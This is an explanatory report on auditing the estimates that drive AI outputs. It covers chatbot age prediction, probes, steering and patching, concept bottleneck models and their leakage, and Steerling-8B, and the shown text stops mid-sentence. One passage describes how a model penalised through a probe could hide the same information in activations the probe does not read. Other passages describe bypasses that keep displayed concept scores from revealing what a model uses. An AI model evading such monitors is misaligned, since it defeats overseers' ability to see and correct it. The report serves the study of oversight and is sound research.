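# Auditing the intermediate estimates that steer an AI system's output

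## Explicit, implicit and stated estimates, and how to check them

An intermediate estimate is a quantity that an AI system computes while producing its output and that can change that output. The ranking software behind a social media feed predicts how likely a user is to like each post and orders the posts accordingly. A self-driving car's software predicts where a cyclist will be in a few seconds, then picks a speed. A chatbot may estimate who is typing, or how likely its own answer is to be right.

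Engineers, regulators and researchers audit these estimates because they can rarely tell from an output alone what caused it. If a chatbot declines to describe a violent film, it may have classed the user as a child, or a single word in the request may have triggered a filter. Those faults need different repairs, and auditors try to tell them apart by examining the estimate.

How hard an estimate is to check depends on its form. An explicit estimate is a separate, named value that the system computes, such as a field called "probability under 18". An implicit estimate has no named place of its own and exists only in a neural network's activations, the numbers the network computes internally while it processes an input. A stated estimate is a model's description in words of its own estimate or reasons, which may not match what it used.

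### One guess in three forms

A chatbot's guess that its user is a child exists today in all three forms. ChatGPT's is explicit. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026) describes a separate model that uses how long an account has existed, when its owner is active, how usage changes over time and what age the owner gave. If the model puts the account under 18, ChatGPT switches on protections against graphic violence, sexual role play and similar material. When OpenAI is not confident either way, it defaults to the safer version. OpenAI's help page *Age prediction in ChatGPT* says users can see an age category in the settings and correct it with a selfie or an identity document if it is wrong. The research system described in *Implicit Minor Detection from Multi-Turn Dialogue in High-Risk AI Interactions* (2026) exposes more, giving a label, a confidence score between 0 and 1, and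 evidence from the dialogue.

A chatbot with no age model can still estimate a user's age implicitly. Chen, Wu and colleagues showed that the activations of LLaMa2Chat-13B, an open chat model, can be used to distinguish conversations with under-13s from those with adolescents, adults and older adults, although no unit in the network is labelled "child" (*Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, 2024). Implied age can also affect a model's output. When Yan, Wu and Le added childlike cues to conversations where nobody gave an age, the film recommendations shifted in all five models they tested (*Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*, 2026).

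An auditor can get a stated estimate by asking the model for it. Stewart, Kraus and colleagues (2026), in *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety*, played recordings of children to audio models and asked whether the speaker was over 13, and separately how old the speaker was. On clips of 5- to 10-year-olds talking freely, a model called Nemotron 3 Nano Omni answered "over 13" for 39.5% of the clips but gave an age over 13 for only 8.9% of them. Random variation between runs can account for a few points of this gap, but hardly for thirty. On short transcripts of 8- to 11-year-olds, the contradiction was reversed, with an average stated age of 22.4 years but "over 13" for just 1.2%. So there was no single stated estimate to audit, and neither answer shows which age, if any, would affect what the model tells a child.

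All three cases fit one structure:

output = f(estimate, remainder)

The remainder is whatever reaches the output without passing through the estimate. In ChatGPT, it includes every word the user types, because the language model reads the conversation directly rather than through the age model. When the estimate is displayed, a route around it is called a bypass.

### Four checks

An estimate is accurate if its value matches the thing it is named after. An auditor checks an explicit age estimate against verified ages. Implicit estimates are harder to check because they can be compared with either who the user is or who the model takes the user to be. Holmov, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *User Model Extraction via Belief Self-Distillation*, point out that the model's belief about its user has no external ground truth. When an instrument correctly reads a wrong belief, the error is in the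 model rather than the instrument.

Coverage is how much of the output depends on the estimate. Use is whether changing the estimate, with the remainder held still, changes the output. These two sound alike and come apart easily, as a small invented example shows. Suppose a chatbot gives every request a caution score:

caution = 2 × child + 3 × word

Here "child" is 1 if the age model puts the user under 18 and 0 otherwise, and "word" is 1 if the request contains a term from a list of harmful ones and 0 otherwise. Each is 1 half the time, and the two are independent. Identity checks show that "child" is right for 95 users in 100, so it is accurate. Switching it from 0 to 1 always raises the score by 2, so the system uses it. Its coverage is its share of the score's variance, a measure of how much a quantity varies. A value that is 1 half the time and 0 otherwise has variance 0.25. The score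 doubles "child", which multiplies its variance by 4 to give 1, and triples "word", which multiplies its variance by 9 to give 2.25. The total is 3.25, so the estimate covers 1/3.25, or 31%, of the score's variance.

That coverage figure depends on the users as well as the system. If only one user in ten is a child, the variance of "child" drops to 0.09 and its coverage to 14%, even though the system hasn't changed. If the chatbot refuses whenever caution reaches 3, the listed word alone decides every refusal, because a child without the word scores 2 and gets a full answer, while an adult with the word scores 3 and gets a refusal. The child estimate then changes the score but never the decision, so an auditor has to say which of the two the check is about. If children use the listed words more often than adults do, the two contributions overlap and there is no unique way to separate them.

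Real models behave much like this. In *Beyond Prompt Heuristics*, Misra, Okite and Mihalcea (2026) attached the line "user is a teen" to every request, so the accuracy of the model's age estimate was not a factor. One of their six models, Qwen3.5-27B, gave no unsuitable answers to requests about substance use or sex, but 80% of its answers to ordinary requests for films and series were unsuitable for a teenager. Changing one adjective, so that the user asked for an "explicit" or "naughty" film, cut that rate by as much as 57 percentage points. The teen line stayed the same, so the difference came from the rest of the request. In Gemini-3-Flash, the same words raised the rate by 57 to 60 points. Some of this variation may be justified because asking for an explicit film is a different request, as Misra and colleagues acknowledge, but Qwen's 80% rate on ordinary requests is harder to justify.

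Stability means that accuracy, coverage and use still hold on new data and after more training, which they often don't. Holmov and colleagues trained classifiers to read user traits from activations, using prompts that opened with an obvious cue. The classifiers scored 0.98 to 0.99 on similar prompts, where 1 is perfect, but 0.39 to 0.43 on natural conversations. A supplier can also change the model. While Stewart and colleagues were collecting data, OpenAI replaced one of the audio models they were testing with a successor that refused the over-13 question on all 924 attempts.

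Training pressure is a subtler threat. Suppose a developer penalises a model for giving an unsuitable answer when an instrument reads "child" from the model's activations. The model can lower the penalty by answering better, or by carrying the same information in activations that the instrument does not read.

*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a large survey by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), proposes five dimensions for judging claims about a network's internals. Three of them, completeness, causal validity and stability, correspond roughly to what this report calls coverage, use and stability.

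### Reading an estimate

The basic way to check an explicit estimate is to log its value and read the log. The logged value should be the one the next component receives. The auditor should also check the input, because a log can accurately record an estimate made from corrupted data. Stewart and colleagues found that a software library had garbled their recordings before sending them to Gemini, another of the audio models. Gemini estimated one 7-year-old's age as 48, then as 7 after a library update. Across the garbled clips, the mean estimate was 36.8 years, while the true mean was 7.4. There was no warning or error code, and the model confidently described mature adult voices.

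Implicit estimates need a probe, a simple model that researchers train to read a quantity from another model's activations. The usual kind is linear. It multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and squashes the sum into a probability:

probability of "child" = σ(w · h + b)

where h is the list of activations at one layer, w the list of weights, b a constant and σ the squashing function. In LLaMa2Chat-13B, h has 5,120 entries. Chen and colleagues had language models role-play users of known age in 4,000 conversations, fitted the weights on 80% of these and tested on the rest. Their best age probe was right 98% of the time, although Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, shows that a classifier given only the text of such conversations does about as well.

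### Changing an estimate

An intervention changes an estimate to see whether the output changes as expected. With an explicit estimate, this can be as simple as overwriting the number and running the rest of the system again. With an implicit estimate, researchers have to edit activations, which they can do in several ways.

Steering adds a chosen direction to the activations:

new h = h + α × v

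The direction v might be a probe's weights, or the average activations for child users minus the average for adults. The strength of the push is set by α. If a stronger push towards "child" makes the answers more childlike, that is evidence that something along v affects the output. Barez and colleagues warn that a push can disturb several features at once, and that a direction found on one task or model may fail on another.

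Removal subtracts from h the part that lies along the probe's direction, so that the probe can no longer read the property there. Researchers then check whether performance drops. A drop is evidence that the network uses the information removed, but the absence of a drop is weaker evidence that it doesn't, because the network may hold the same information elsewhere.

Patching copies activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) lists causal tracing and interchange intervention among its other names. *PatchLens* (2026), which adapts such methods for non-experts, illustrates patching with two prompts and three runs. In the first two runs, "The Eiffel Tower is in" leads to "Paris", and "The Colosseum is in" leads to "Rome". In the third, the researcher feeds in the Colosseum prompt again but overwrites the activations at one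 layer and word position with those saved from the Eiffel Tower run. If the answer moves towards "Paris", those activations carried enough information to shift it. If the answer doesn't change, the information that matters is elsewhere. The researcher then repeats this across layers and positions.

Misra and colleagues used patching to find where their single adjective took effect. They copied the adjective's activations between the plain and altered versions of 51 requests, in both directions. In the early layers, the rate of unsuitable answers shifted with the copied word, but the effect disappeared before the middle layers. Earlier research ties early layers to the meaning of individual words, so this result fits a reaction to vocabulary better than reasoning about what suits a teenager.

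### Information can be present without being used

A successful probe shows that the activations contain information about a property, but not that the model uses it. Researchers fit the probe's weights to labels they supply, without reference to the model's output. A probe for the user's age would therefore score equally well if every later layer ignored that information.

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained models to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense so that tense could not help. Probes still detected tense in those models with around 80% accuracy, about as well as in models trained on mixed tenses. Much of the tense information came from word representations learned in earlier, separate training.

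*Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) tested whether BERT, an early language model, uses the information a probe can read from it, by removing that information and measuring how well BERT still predicted words. A probe could tell where phrases begin with 85% accuracy, but removing that information left word prediction accuracy at 94%. Removing fine-grained part of speech, which a probe could read with 90% accuracy, reduced word prediction accuracy from 94% to 12%. Part of that drop came from the amount of editing, since removing an equal number of random directions also reduced accuracy, to 56%.

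Newer models show the same gap. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) split a truth probe for Gemma-2-9B-Instruct into smaller features. Deleting features that both the probe and the model's answer depended on flipped up to 27% of true/false answers. Deleting features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%. Over five repeats with a smaller set of features, the rates for shared and probe-only features were closer, at 10.5% and 5.9%, so the probe-only features do affect the model's answers, but weakly.

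A model can also use information that a probe fails to find. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports that in image models that count objects, patching certain activations flips the predicted count, even though probes recover little about the count from them. A failed probe is therefore poor evidence that an estimate is absent.

Chen and colleagues trained two kinds of age probe, which are relevant to the child example. The probe that read age slightly better (0.98 against 0.96) was worse at steering the model. Pushing the model along that probe's direction produced answers suited to the chosen age group on 27 of 30 questions, compared with all 30 for the other probe. Three questions is a small margin, but the same ordering held for gender, education and socioeconomic status.

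### Two hypotheses about explicit estimates

The hypothesis in favour of explicit estimates is that a named value makes oversight easier because people can act on it. An overseer can log an age estimate, compare it with verified ages, set a rule for uncertain cases and overwrite it. An adult whom ChatGPT has classed as under 18 can find the category and correct it, whereas a purely implicit estimate gives the user no category to find. *Mind Modeling* (2026), a proposal for personalised systems, argues that a system with explicit, revisable hypotheses about its user can justify a decision by citing the hypothesis behind it and how uncertain that hypothesis was. Chen and colleagues found some evidence from users when they showed 19 people a live display of the traits their probes read. The display helped them spot biased answers, though most of the 19 were students or researchers. If this hypothesis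 is right, auditors should catch more errors where estimates are explicit, and overwriting the value should reliably change what the system does.

The opposing hypothesis is that an explicit estimate distracts people from the rest of the system. A regulator who sees an accurate age estimate may conclude that children are safe, even though a model with the right age in its prompt can still recommend adult films to a teenager. Computing an explicit estimate also doesn't stop the rest of the system from forming an implicit one. ChatGPT's language model reads the conversation whatever the age model outputs, and the two could disagree without anyone noticing. Explicit estimates of personal traits also create a burden, since adults whom the system gets wrong must hand over a selfie or an identity document to correct the error. If this hypothesis holds, coverage in working systems should be low,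 or should shrink as developers train for performance, and audits that check only accuracy should pass systems that would fail the other three checks.

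## Image classifiers that must name concepts first

A concept bottleneck model is a classifier that scores a list of named concepts, such as "red wing" or "bone spur", and then predicts a label from those scores alone. By design, the displayed scores therefore include every estimate used to predict the label. If explicit estimates make oversight easier for any kind of model, they should do so for this one. Most of these models classify images, but Steerling-8B, a language model built around a concept layer, extends the idea to text.

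### From image to concepts to label

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, showed how to turn an ordinary neural network into a concept bottleneck model. They resized one layer so that it had one unit per concept, and trained each unit to match human annotations of that concept. The network then works in two steps:

concept scores = g(image)

label = f(concept scores)

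Here g is the large part of the network that processes pixels, and f is a small part that turns scores into a label. People have to annotate concepts only for the training images. On a new image, a user can read the scores, overwrite one and run f again.

Their first task was to grade the severity of osteoarthritis from 36,369 knee X-rays, on a scale from 0 to 3. The ten concepts were signs radiologists look for, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. Their second task was to name the species in 11,788 bird photographs from CUB, a data set covering 200 species. The 112 yes/no concepts for this task describe features such as wing colour and beak shape.

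*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) points out that the X-ray concept labels belong to individual images, so two knees with the same grade can have different concepts, while the bird labels belong to whole species. Crowdworkers had annotated each bird photograph separately, but their annotations were noisy, so Koh and colleagues took a majority vote within each species. If more than half the crows in the data had black wings, they labelled every crow as black-winged.

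They compared three ways of training:

- Independent: train g to predict the human concept annotations, and separately train f on the annotations themselves. The label predictor first meets g's imperfect scores when the model is in use.
- Sequential: train g first, then train f on g's scores, so that f can adapt to g's mistakes.
- Joint: train both together to minimise a single sum, label error + λ × concept error. The number λ sets how heavily concept errors count. At zero, the result is an ordinary classifier whose units have no particular meaning.

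For the joint models, Koh and colleagues set λ to 1 for the X-rays and 0.01 for the birds, because these values gave the best label accuracy while keeping concept accuracy high. The table gives their test errors. The X-ray figures are root mean square errors in grade, and the others are percentages of wrong answers.

| Training | X-ray grade error | Bird species error | Bird concept error |
|---|---|---|---|
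| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% | 3.4% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% | 3.4% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% | 3.1% |
| Ordinary classifier | 0.441 | 17.5% | 9.3% (read by probes) |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on X-rays, but it lowered species accuracy on birds by more than six percentage points, most of which joint training recovered. The last column is evidence for explicit estimates, because linear probes on the ordinary classifier made three times as many concept errors as the models trained to display those concepts.

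The bottleneck models were also more robust to changes in background. Koh and colleagues pasted each bird species onto its own type of background for training, then shuffled the backgrounds for testing. The ordinary classifier misidentified 62.7% of the birds, while the bottleneck models misidentified 48% to 50%. Many species share a concept such as "black wing", so the concept appears against many backgrounds in training and the model is less likely to associate it with one.

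The joint model's bird result is harder to explain. Its species error rate was 4.4 percentage points lower than the sequential model's, although both had the same 112 units and almost the same concept accuracy. Slightly better concept predictions might explain some of the difference, but the rest also had to come through the concept scores, since f has no other input.

### Correcting the concepts

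Koh and colleagues also tested whether correcting a concept improves the label. They simulated an expert's corrections by replacing predicted concepts with the recorded annotations. For X-rays, they started with the concepts that had helped most on separate data, and replacing two of the ten cut the grading error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. For birds, they replaced groups of related concepts, such as all the wing colours, in random order, and it took several groups to produce a large gain.

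The benefit of correcting concepts depended on how Koh and colleagues had trained the model and on the design of f. Independent models improved most when every concept was replaced, which makes sense because their label predictors had learned from true values. A joint X-ray model with λ set to 0.01 got slightly worse. A version in which f was a single linear layer was as accurate as the usual three-layer version before any correction but gained less from corrections, and they could not say why. Neither label accuracy nor concept accuracy was enough to predict how well corrections would work.

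The X-ray gains may also be somewhat inflated. Radiologists had assessed most of the concepts only in people who had osteoarthritis in at least one knee at some point. For everyone else, Koh and colleagues followed an earlier analysis and filled in zeros. A zero among the "true" concept values can therefore indicate a low grade as well as describe the knee.

### How 0.91 and 0.97 can give away a species

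Leakage occurs when a concept score carries information beyond the concept the score is named after, and the rest of the model uses that information. This can happen even when the score has little room for extra information, as an invented example shows.

Suppose a model has to tell male cardinals from male summer tanagers, which are equally common in its data, and "red wing" is the only concept on its list. Both birds have red wings, so the correct value is always 1, and a label predictor that received only correct values could be right only half the time. Joint training can teach the model to separate the species by giving cardinals a score of 0.91 and tanagers 0.97. The label predictor can then classify every bird correctly with a threshold of 0.94. Concept accuracy is also perfect, because both scores round to 1.

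The training objective strongly favours this code. With the usual logarithmic penalty, a score of 0.91 for a true concept gives a penalty of 0.094 and a score of 0.97 gives 0.030, an average of 0.062. At λ = 0.01, that adds about 0.0006 to the total loss, whereas guessing between the two species would add 0.693.

An overseer looks at a cardinal, sees the red wing and raises the score from 0.91 to 1. The overseer is right about the wing, but the new value is above the threshold, so the label changes from "cardinal" to "tanager". Rounding every score to 0 or 1 before it reaches f would remove the code, but accuracy would drop back to 50%.

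Koh and colleagues had a version of this problem. The label predictors in their joint bird models received raw concept scores before conversion to probabilities. Probabilities of 0.91 and 0.97 correspond to raw scores of 2.31 and 3.48, which are further apart. No single raw score means "yes", so they corrected a concept by setting its score to the 5th or 95th percentile of its values in training. When they gave the label predictors probabilities instead, corrections worked better, but species error before correction rose from 19.9% to 22.4%.

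Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025), in *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, proposed a way to measure leakage:

concept-task leakage = max(0, [I(score; label) − I(true concept; label)] / H(label))

H(label) is the uncertainty about the label, and I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. In the example, the uncertainty about the species is 1 bit. Knowing the score removes all of it and knowing the true concept removes none, so leakage is 1, the highest possible value. A related measure, interconcept leakage, compares the mutual information between two scores with that between the two true concepts.

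Leakage may not show up in accuracy at all. Parisini and colleagues trained two models on synthetic 3D shapes, with λ = 0.1 and λ = 0.01, and both reached an accuracy of 1.000 on concepts and labels. When they replaced every concept score with the true concept, the λ = 0.1 model did as well as a label predictor trained on true concepts, while the λ = 0.01 model fell 67 points short. The correlation between concept-task leakage and this shortfall ranged from 0.49 to 0.84 across eight benchmark settings, and was 0.72 on CUB.

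A developer can also train a model to reduce measured leakage. In *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models*, Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues (2026) added a leakage penalty to a model that classifies news articles from a photograph and text. They report the best trade-off between leakage, concept detection and label accuracy among the methods they compared. But a low leakage score is weaker evidence of low leakage once a model has been trained to reduce that score. This penalty also measures each concept separately, so information about the label could survive in combinations of concept scores.

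### Concept embedding models

In a concept embedding model, each concept gets two lists of numbers, or vectors, as well as a score. One vector, v⁺, stands for the concept being present and the other, v⁻, for its being absent. The network computes both from the image, derives the score from them, and passes on a blend:

vector passed on = score × v⁺ + (1 − score) × v⁻

The label predictor receives these blends, one per concept. An overseer who sets the score to 1 makes the model pass on v⁺ alone.

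These models are usually more accurate than ordinary concept bottleneck models, partly because the vectors they blend, v⁺ and v⁻, differ from image to image. A model can display "red wing: 1.00" for two photographs and still pass different vectors to the label predictor, one typical of cardinals and the other of tanagers. This is a bypass because the labels differ even though the display is the same. In the example of 0.91 and 0.97, the displayed number at least contained the extra information.

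Correcting a score leaves the bypass open, because v⁺ carries the same species information before and after the correction. Developers also prepare these models for correction by setting some scores to their true values at random during training. As a result, Parisini and colleagues note, a concept embedding model with more leakage can respond better to corrections than one with less. A good response to correction is therefore poor evidence that the displayed scores include all the information the model uses to make its prediction.

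### Where the accuracy on birds comes from

CUB became the standard image benchmark for concept models, and researchers usually compare designs by their species and concept accuracy on it. *Auditing Where Concept Bottleneck Accuracy Comes From on CUB* (Saralajew, Pastor and colleagues, 2026) examines what produces that accuracy.

The species-level concept labels that Koh and colleagues introduced agree with the original annotations of individual photographs on only about 82% of image-concept pairs. Keeping only the annotations that crowdworkers were most certain about raises agreement to about 84% but discards nearly half the pairs. Some mismatches occur because the species label lists the colour of a tail or leg that is out of view in the photograph. Others occur because males and females look different and the majority vote gives both the same label. Some of the original annotations are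 also wrong, since a single crowdworker labelled each photograph.

This makes high concept accuracy suspicious. A model that reproduced the per-image annotations perfectly would score 82% against the species-level labels, but the concept models in the audit scored about 95%. An expert might do better than the crowdworkers, but still couldn't see a leg hidden behind a branch. A model that recognises the species can fill in all 112 labels without checking any of them, because every photograph of that species has the same labels.

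Saralajew and colleagues then tested three kinds of classifier on the concepts alone, giving them the per-image annotations and no pictures. The best named the right species 37.5% of the time, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Reported accuracies for widely used concept models exceed 70%. The annotations are noisy, and yes/no labels lose shades and degrees that an image contains, so 37.5% is a reference point rather than an upper limit. Even so, the difference is too large to credit to the named concepts without further evidence.

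Some of the difference does not pass through the displayed concept scores. Saralajew and colleagues trained probes to predict the species from those scores and compared the probes' predictions with the models' own.

| Model | Concept labels used in training | Model's species accuracy | Probe on displayed scores | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concept embedding | Species-level | 76.9% | 69.7% | 7.2 points |
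| Concept embedding | Per-image | 67.5% | 52.2% | 15.3 points |
| Concept bottleneck | Species-level | 72.6% | 69.0% | 3.6 points |
| Concept bottleneck | Per-image | 58.2% | 57.2% | 1.0 point |

For the embedding model trained on per-image labels, a probe on the internal vectors reached 68.6%, about the same as the model itself, so the vectors contained the missing information and the probing method could find it. The smaller gaps for the ordinary bottleneck model are harder to interpret. Its label predictor receives only concept scores, so a true bypass should be impossible, and Saralajew and colleagues acknowledge that some of the gap may come from fitting the probe after training.

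Most of the species information was in the displayed scores themselves. To find out how it got into them, the researchers built variants of one model and measured how accurately a probe could predict the species from each variant's scores. The size of the image region each score could depend on mattered most. With a standard network, in which a "wing colour" score can depend on the whole photograph, the probe was 72% accurate. When each score could depend only on a 33-by-33-pixel patch, accuracy fell to 43%, not far above the 37.5% that the annotations support. Patches 17 and 9 pixels wide gave 32% and 16%.

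The fall from 72% to 43% measures leakage imperfectly, because concept accuracy also fell, from 96% to 90%, and a small patch can't show a bird's size or overall shape, which are legitimate concepts on the list. Saralajew and colleagues say that changing the network may also have altered more than the patch size. A second comparison is less affected by these problems because it kept the patches at 33 pixels and changed only the training. With the species task added, the probe identified species from the scores with 55% accuracy, up from 43%, while concept accuracy dropped from 90% to 71%.

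Local patches also let the researchers see which part of the bird produced a score. With species-level labels, the highest response fell near the right part for 80% of head concepts but only 18% of body concepts. The model often predicted body, wing and tail concepts from the head, which is the most distinctive part of many species. Training on per-image labels lowered the head figure to 59% and raised the body figure to 46%, but tails and legs remained below 10%.

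In their last test, Saralajew and colleagues blurred the body part that a concept describes and checked whether the concept's score fell. The concept embedding model's scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, dropped by an average of 0.034, compared with about 0.017 when the blur was in a random place. Yet the blur changed the predicted species in 19.4% of cases, so a user watching the scores would have seen almost no sign that the answer had changed. The patch-based model's scores dropped by an average of 0.437 on a scale from −1 to 1, but the drop was much larger for the head (0.755) than for other parts (0.135).

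The audit covered one data set and did not test corrections, but its results explain why corrections might fail. If the model bases its wing score on the head, an overseer who corrects the score by looking at the wing is relying on a part of the image the model did not use for that score.

### The case for some leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that leakage should not be removed, because concept lists are nearly always incomplete and a model limited to an incomplete list will be too inaccurate to use. For example, a classifier can't reliably recognise reptiles if "scales" isn't on the list. Parisini and colleagues, who want less leakage, give a medical example of the same problem. The right treatment for a cancer depends on whether it has spread, which concepts from a local biopsy can't show.

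Espinosa Zarlenga considers leakage benign if it meets two conditions, sufficiency and localisation. Sufficiency means that the model keeps all the information about the label that is in the image but missing from the concept list. Localisation means that the information about each concept is kept separate from the rest, in the part of the model that a correction changes. To encourage both, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training penalty for label errors made after every concept has been set to its true value. This teaches the label predictor to respond to corrections while still using the leaked information.

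The main experiment used only 22 of CUB's concepts. It compared an independently trained bottleneck, which had almost no leakage, with a hybrid that added 500 unnamed units to the 22 concepts. The bottleneck identified 47.6% of the species correctly and the hybrid 73.3%, though their concept scores were nearly equal (93.9 and 93.7 out of 100 on a standard measure of ranking quality). Corrections also improved the hybrid's results, but they did not improve those of large hybrids trained without the extra term.

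Espinosa Zarlenga then checked whether the hybrid used its concepts the same way as the strict model, by comparing the five inputs with the largest weights for each species. The two models shared 4.3 of the five on average. Two strict models trained from different random starting points shared 4.5, and a hybrid trained without the extra term shared only 2.0 with the strict model. This is good evidence that the hybrid uses its named concepts sensibly, but weak evidence about coverage, because 500 small weights can add up to more than five large ones. The unnamed units are the obvious source of the 26-point gain, so they probably determine the predicted species for at least a quarter of the birds.

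Espinosa Zarlenga responds to this kind of objection by arguing that no model can fully explain its predictions when its concept list is incomplete, so the more accurate model is the better choice. That is persuasive if the aim is to get the right label. But an important difference for an auditor is that anyone can check the strict model's calculation, because its answer, though often wrong about the bird, follows entirely from the 22 numbers on display, whereas the hybrid's answer depends partly on information that isn't displayed.

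The two sides also disagree about when a list of concepts is complete. Espinosa Zarlenga treats CUB's full set of 112 concepts as complete because each species has its own profile of labels. Saralajew and colleagues call the same benchmark incomplete because the concepts annotated in a given photograph usually do not identify the species. Both are right about the labels they use. The choice of labels also affects the measure of concept-task leakage, which subtracts whatever the "true" concepts reveal about the task label. If those concepts are species-level labels, they already contain information that isn't in the photograph, and the measure will not detect leakage in a model that reproduces it.

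### When correcting one concept makes things worse

Espinosa Zarlenga's training term deals with the case where someone corrects every concept, but in practice an overseer will check only a few. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, including Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) studies what happens when only some concepts are corrected.

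Correcting only some of a model's estimates can make its output worse, even when the model is very simple. Suppose an X-ray model computes severity by adding a score for bone spurs to a score for joint narrowing. The true scores are both 1, so the true severity is 2. The model scores spurs at 0 and narrowing at 2, but the errors cancel and the severity is still right. If a radiologist corrects only the spurs score, the severity rises to 3. Correcting the narrowing score as well brings it back to 2.

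Verghese and colleagues define the harm of correcting a set of concepts as the average loss afterwards minus the average loss before, where loss is a numerical penalty for wrong predictions. They prove that Espinosa Zarlenga's two conditions, localisation and sufficiency, do not rule out harm. Even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency holds arbitrarily closely, correcting the concepts can raise the loss by any amount. The conditions describe where the information is stored, but they do not constrain how the label predictor responds to combinations of corrected scores and leaked information that did not occur in training.

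To see how often this happens, the researchers trained hybrid models on 80 sets of 50 CUB concepts and corrected the concepts one at a time in 512 random orders. Without special training, correcting all 50 made predictions worse on average. When training included Espinosa Zarlenga's term, full correction helped slightly, but in 91.2% of the orders the loss was at some point higher than with no correction. Harm was greater for concept sets that left more of the species information unexplained.

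Verghese and colleagues added a second term, which penalises any single correction that raises the loss. The share of orders with a harmful point fell to 51.4%, and species accuracy stayed at about 78%. The size of the harm fell more sharply. Its largest value during correction averaged 0.0054 with Espinosa Zarlenga's term alone and 0.0004 with both terms. These values are small, and the 91.2% figure counts a rise of any size. But correcting all 50 concepts brought an average benefit of only 0.0019, so with the first term alone, an overseer who stopped partway could lose more than a complete correction would have gained. Verghese and colleagues also define harm as an average across many images, so a model with no harm by this definition could still get worse on the particular image a radiologist is reading.

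The disagreement about leakage is partly about what people want from the scores. Espinosa Zarlenga measures whether labels are accurate and improve with correction, and Verghese and colleagues measure whether they improve at every step of correction. A model could do well on both measures while its wing score depended on the bird's head. Saralajew and colleagues test for this by checking which parts of the image change a score and how much of the label the scores can account for. People who overwrite scores only to get better labels can accept leakage if the model has been trained for partial corrections. But reading the scores to learn why a model chose a label requires Saralajew and colleagues' tests, and the common models do badly on them on CUB.

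### Do people catch more errors?

In both the CUB correction experiments and those of Koh and colleagues, the researchers replaced scores with recorded annotations. The results show what a correction does once somebody has noticed a mistake, but not whether people notice mistakes in the first place. An older set of experiments gives reason to be cautious about assuming that they do.

*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) reports four preregistered experiments with 3,800 people recruited online. Participants estimated the prices of New York flats with help from a model that added up a fixed amount for each feature, such as $350,000 per bathroom. Some participants saw these amounts, and others saw only the predicted price. The model used either two features or eight. Everyone saw the same flats and predictions, so any difference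 in behaviour came from how the model was presented.

In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the workings of the two-feature model were best at guessing what it would predict. They did not follow its good predictions any more closely than people who saw only the output of the eight-feature model. The experiment also included a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model badly overpriced. Seeing the workings made people worse at correcting this error, and they stayed closer to the inflated price than people who hadn't seen them. A second experiment, with 750 people and prices scaled down to typical American levels, gave the same result.

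The effect disappeared in the third experiment, in which about 1,000 people priced every flat themselves before they saw the model. Those who saw its workings corrected the error as well as the others. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspected that the numbers on the screen had distracted people from the odd flat. In the fourth experiment, 800 people again saw the prediction first, and half also saw a warning that the flat had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. Seeing the workings again made people worse at correcting the price when there was no warning, but made no significant difference when there was one.

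The participants were laypeople pricing flats, and they saw a model's weights, whereas a concept model shows its scores for the case at hand. A radiologist who knows what a bone spur looks like may do much better. But a display of at most eight weights drew participants' attention away from the flat's three bathrooms, which were in plain view, and a CUB model displays 112 scores.

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suggest asking people for their own judgement first, flagging unusual cases, and hiding a model's workings until someone requests them. With a concept model, a radiologist could mark the bone spurs on an X-ray before seeing the model's score for them. The radiologist's judgement would then be based on the X-ray, and a disagreement with the model would show which score to check.

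## Steerling-8B, a language model built around a concept layer

Steerling-8B is a language model with 8 billion parameters and a concept layer just before its output. The startup Guide Labs released it in February 2026 and published a technical report later that year. The model scores about 135,000 concepts to choose each token (a word or piece of a word), whereas the bird classifiers in the previous section scored 112 to choose one label per photograph. Anyone running the model can compute how much each concept contributed to the choice of a token.

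About a quarter of these concepts had names before training began. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (Madsen, Ismail and colleagues, 2026), the technical report, describes how Guide Labs built the list. One language model tagged 44 million short passages, software clustered the tags, and the language model named each cluster. After merging duplicates and adding a few labels for tone and similar attributes, Guide Labs had 33,732 known concepts. A smaller model then labelled the whole training text with them. The labels show which concepts appear in a passage, but not at which word.

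Earlier concept bottleneck language models used much narrower lists of concepts. According to Madsen and colleagues, Sun and colleagues (2025) had ChatGPT define concepts for three collections of reviews and news, such as world, sport, business and technology for the news articles. A short list can cover most of what matters for sorting news, but a model that writes on any topic needs information that no list contains. Steerling-8B therefore has two more channels: 101,196 discovered concepts, which the model formed without labels, and a residual for the remaining information.

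### One token, step by step

Suppose a tenant asks about a deposit and the model has to fill the gap in "the landlord ___ return it within 30 days". Steerling-8B is a diffusion model, so it fills gaps within a block of 64 tokens in any order. For this gap, it does the following:

1. An ordinary 32-layer network reads the visible text and produces a hidden state, a list of 4,096 numbers.
2. Two small networks give every known and discovered concept a score between 0 and 1. The model keeps the top 32 known and the top 128 discovered concepts.
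3. Each concept has its own learned vector of 4,096 numbers. The model multiplies the vectors by their scores and adds them up, which gives a known part and a discovered part.
4. The model subtracts both parts from the hidden state to get the residual, then passes on the sum of all three.
5. The output layer multiplies this sum by a list of weights for each token in the vocabulary. The result is the token's logit, and a higher logit makes the token more likely.

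The last step only multiplies and adds, so the logit splits exactly:

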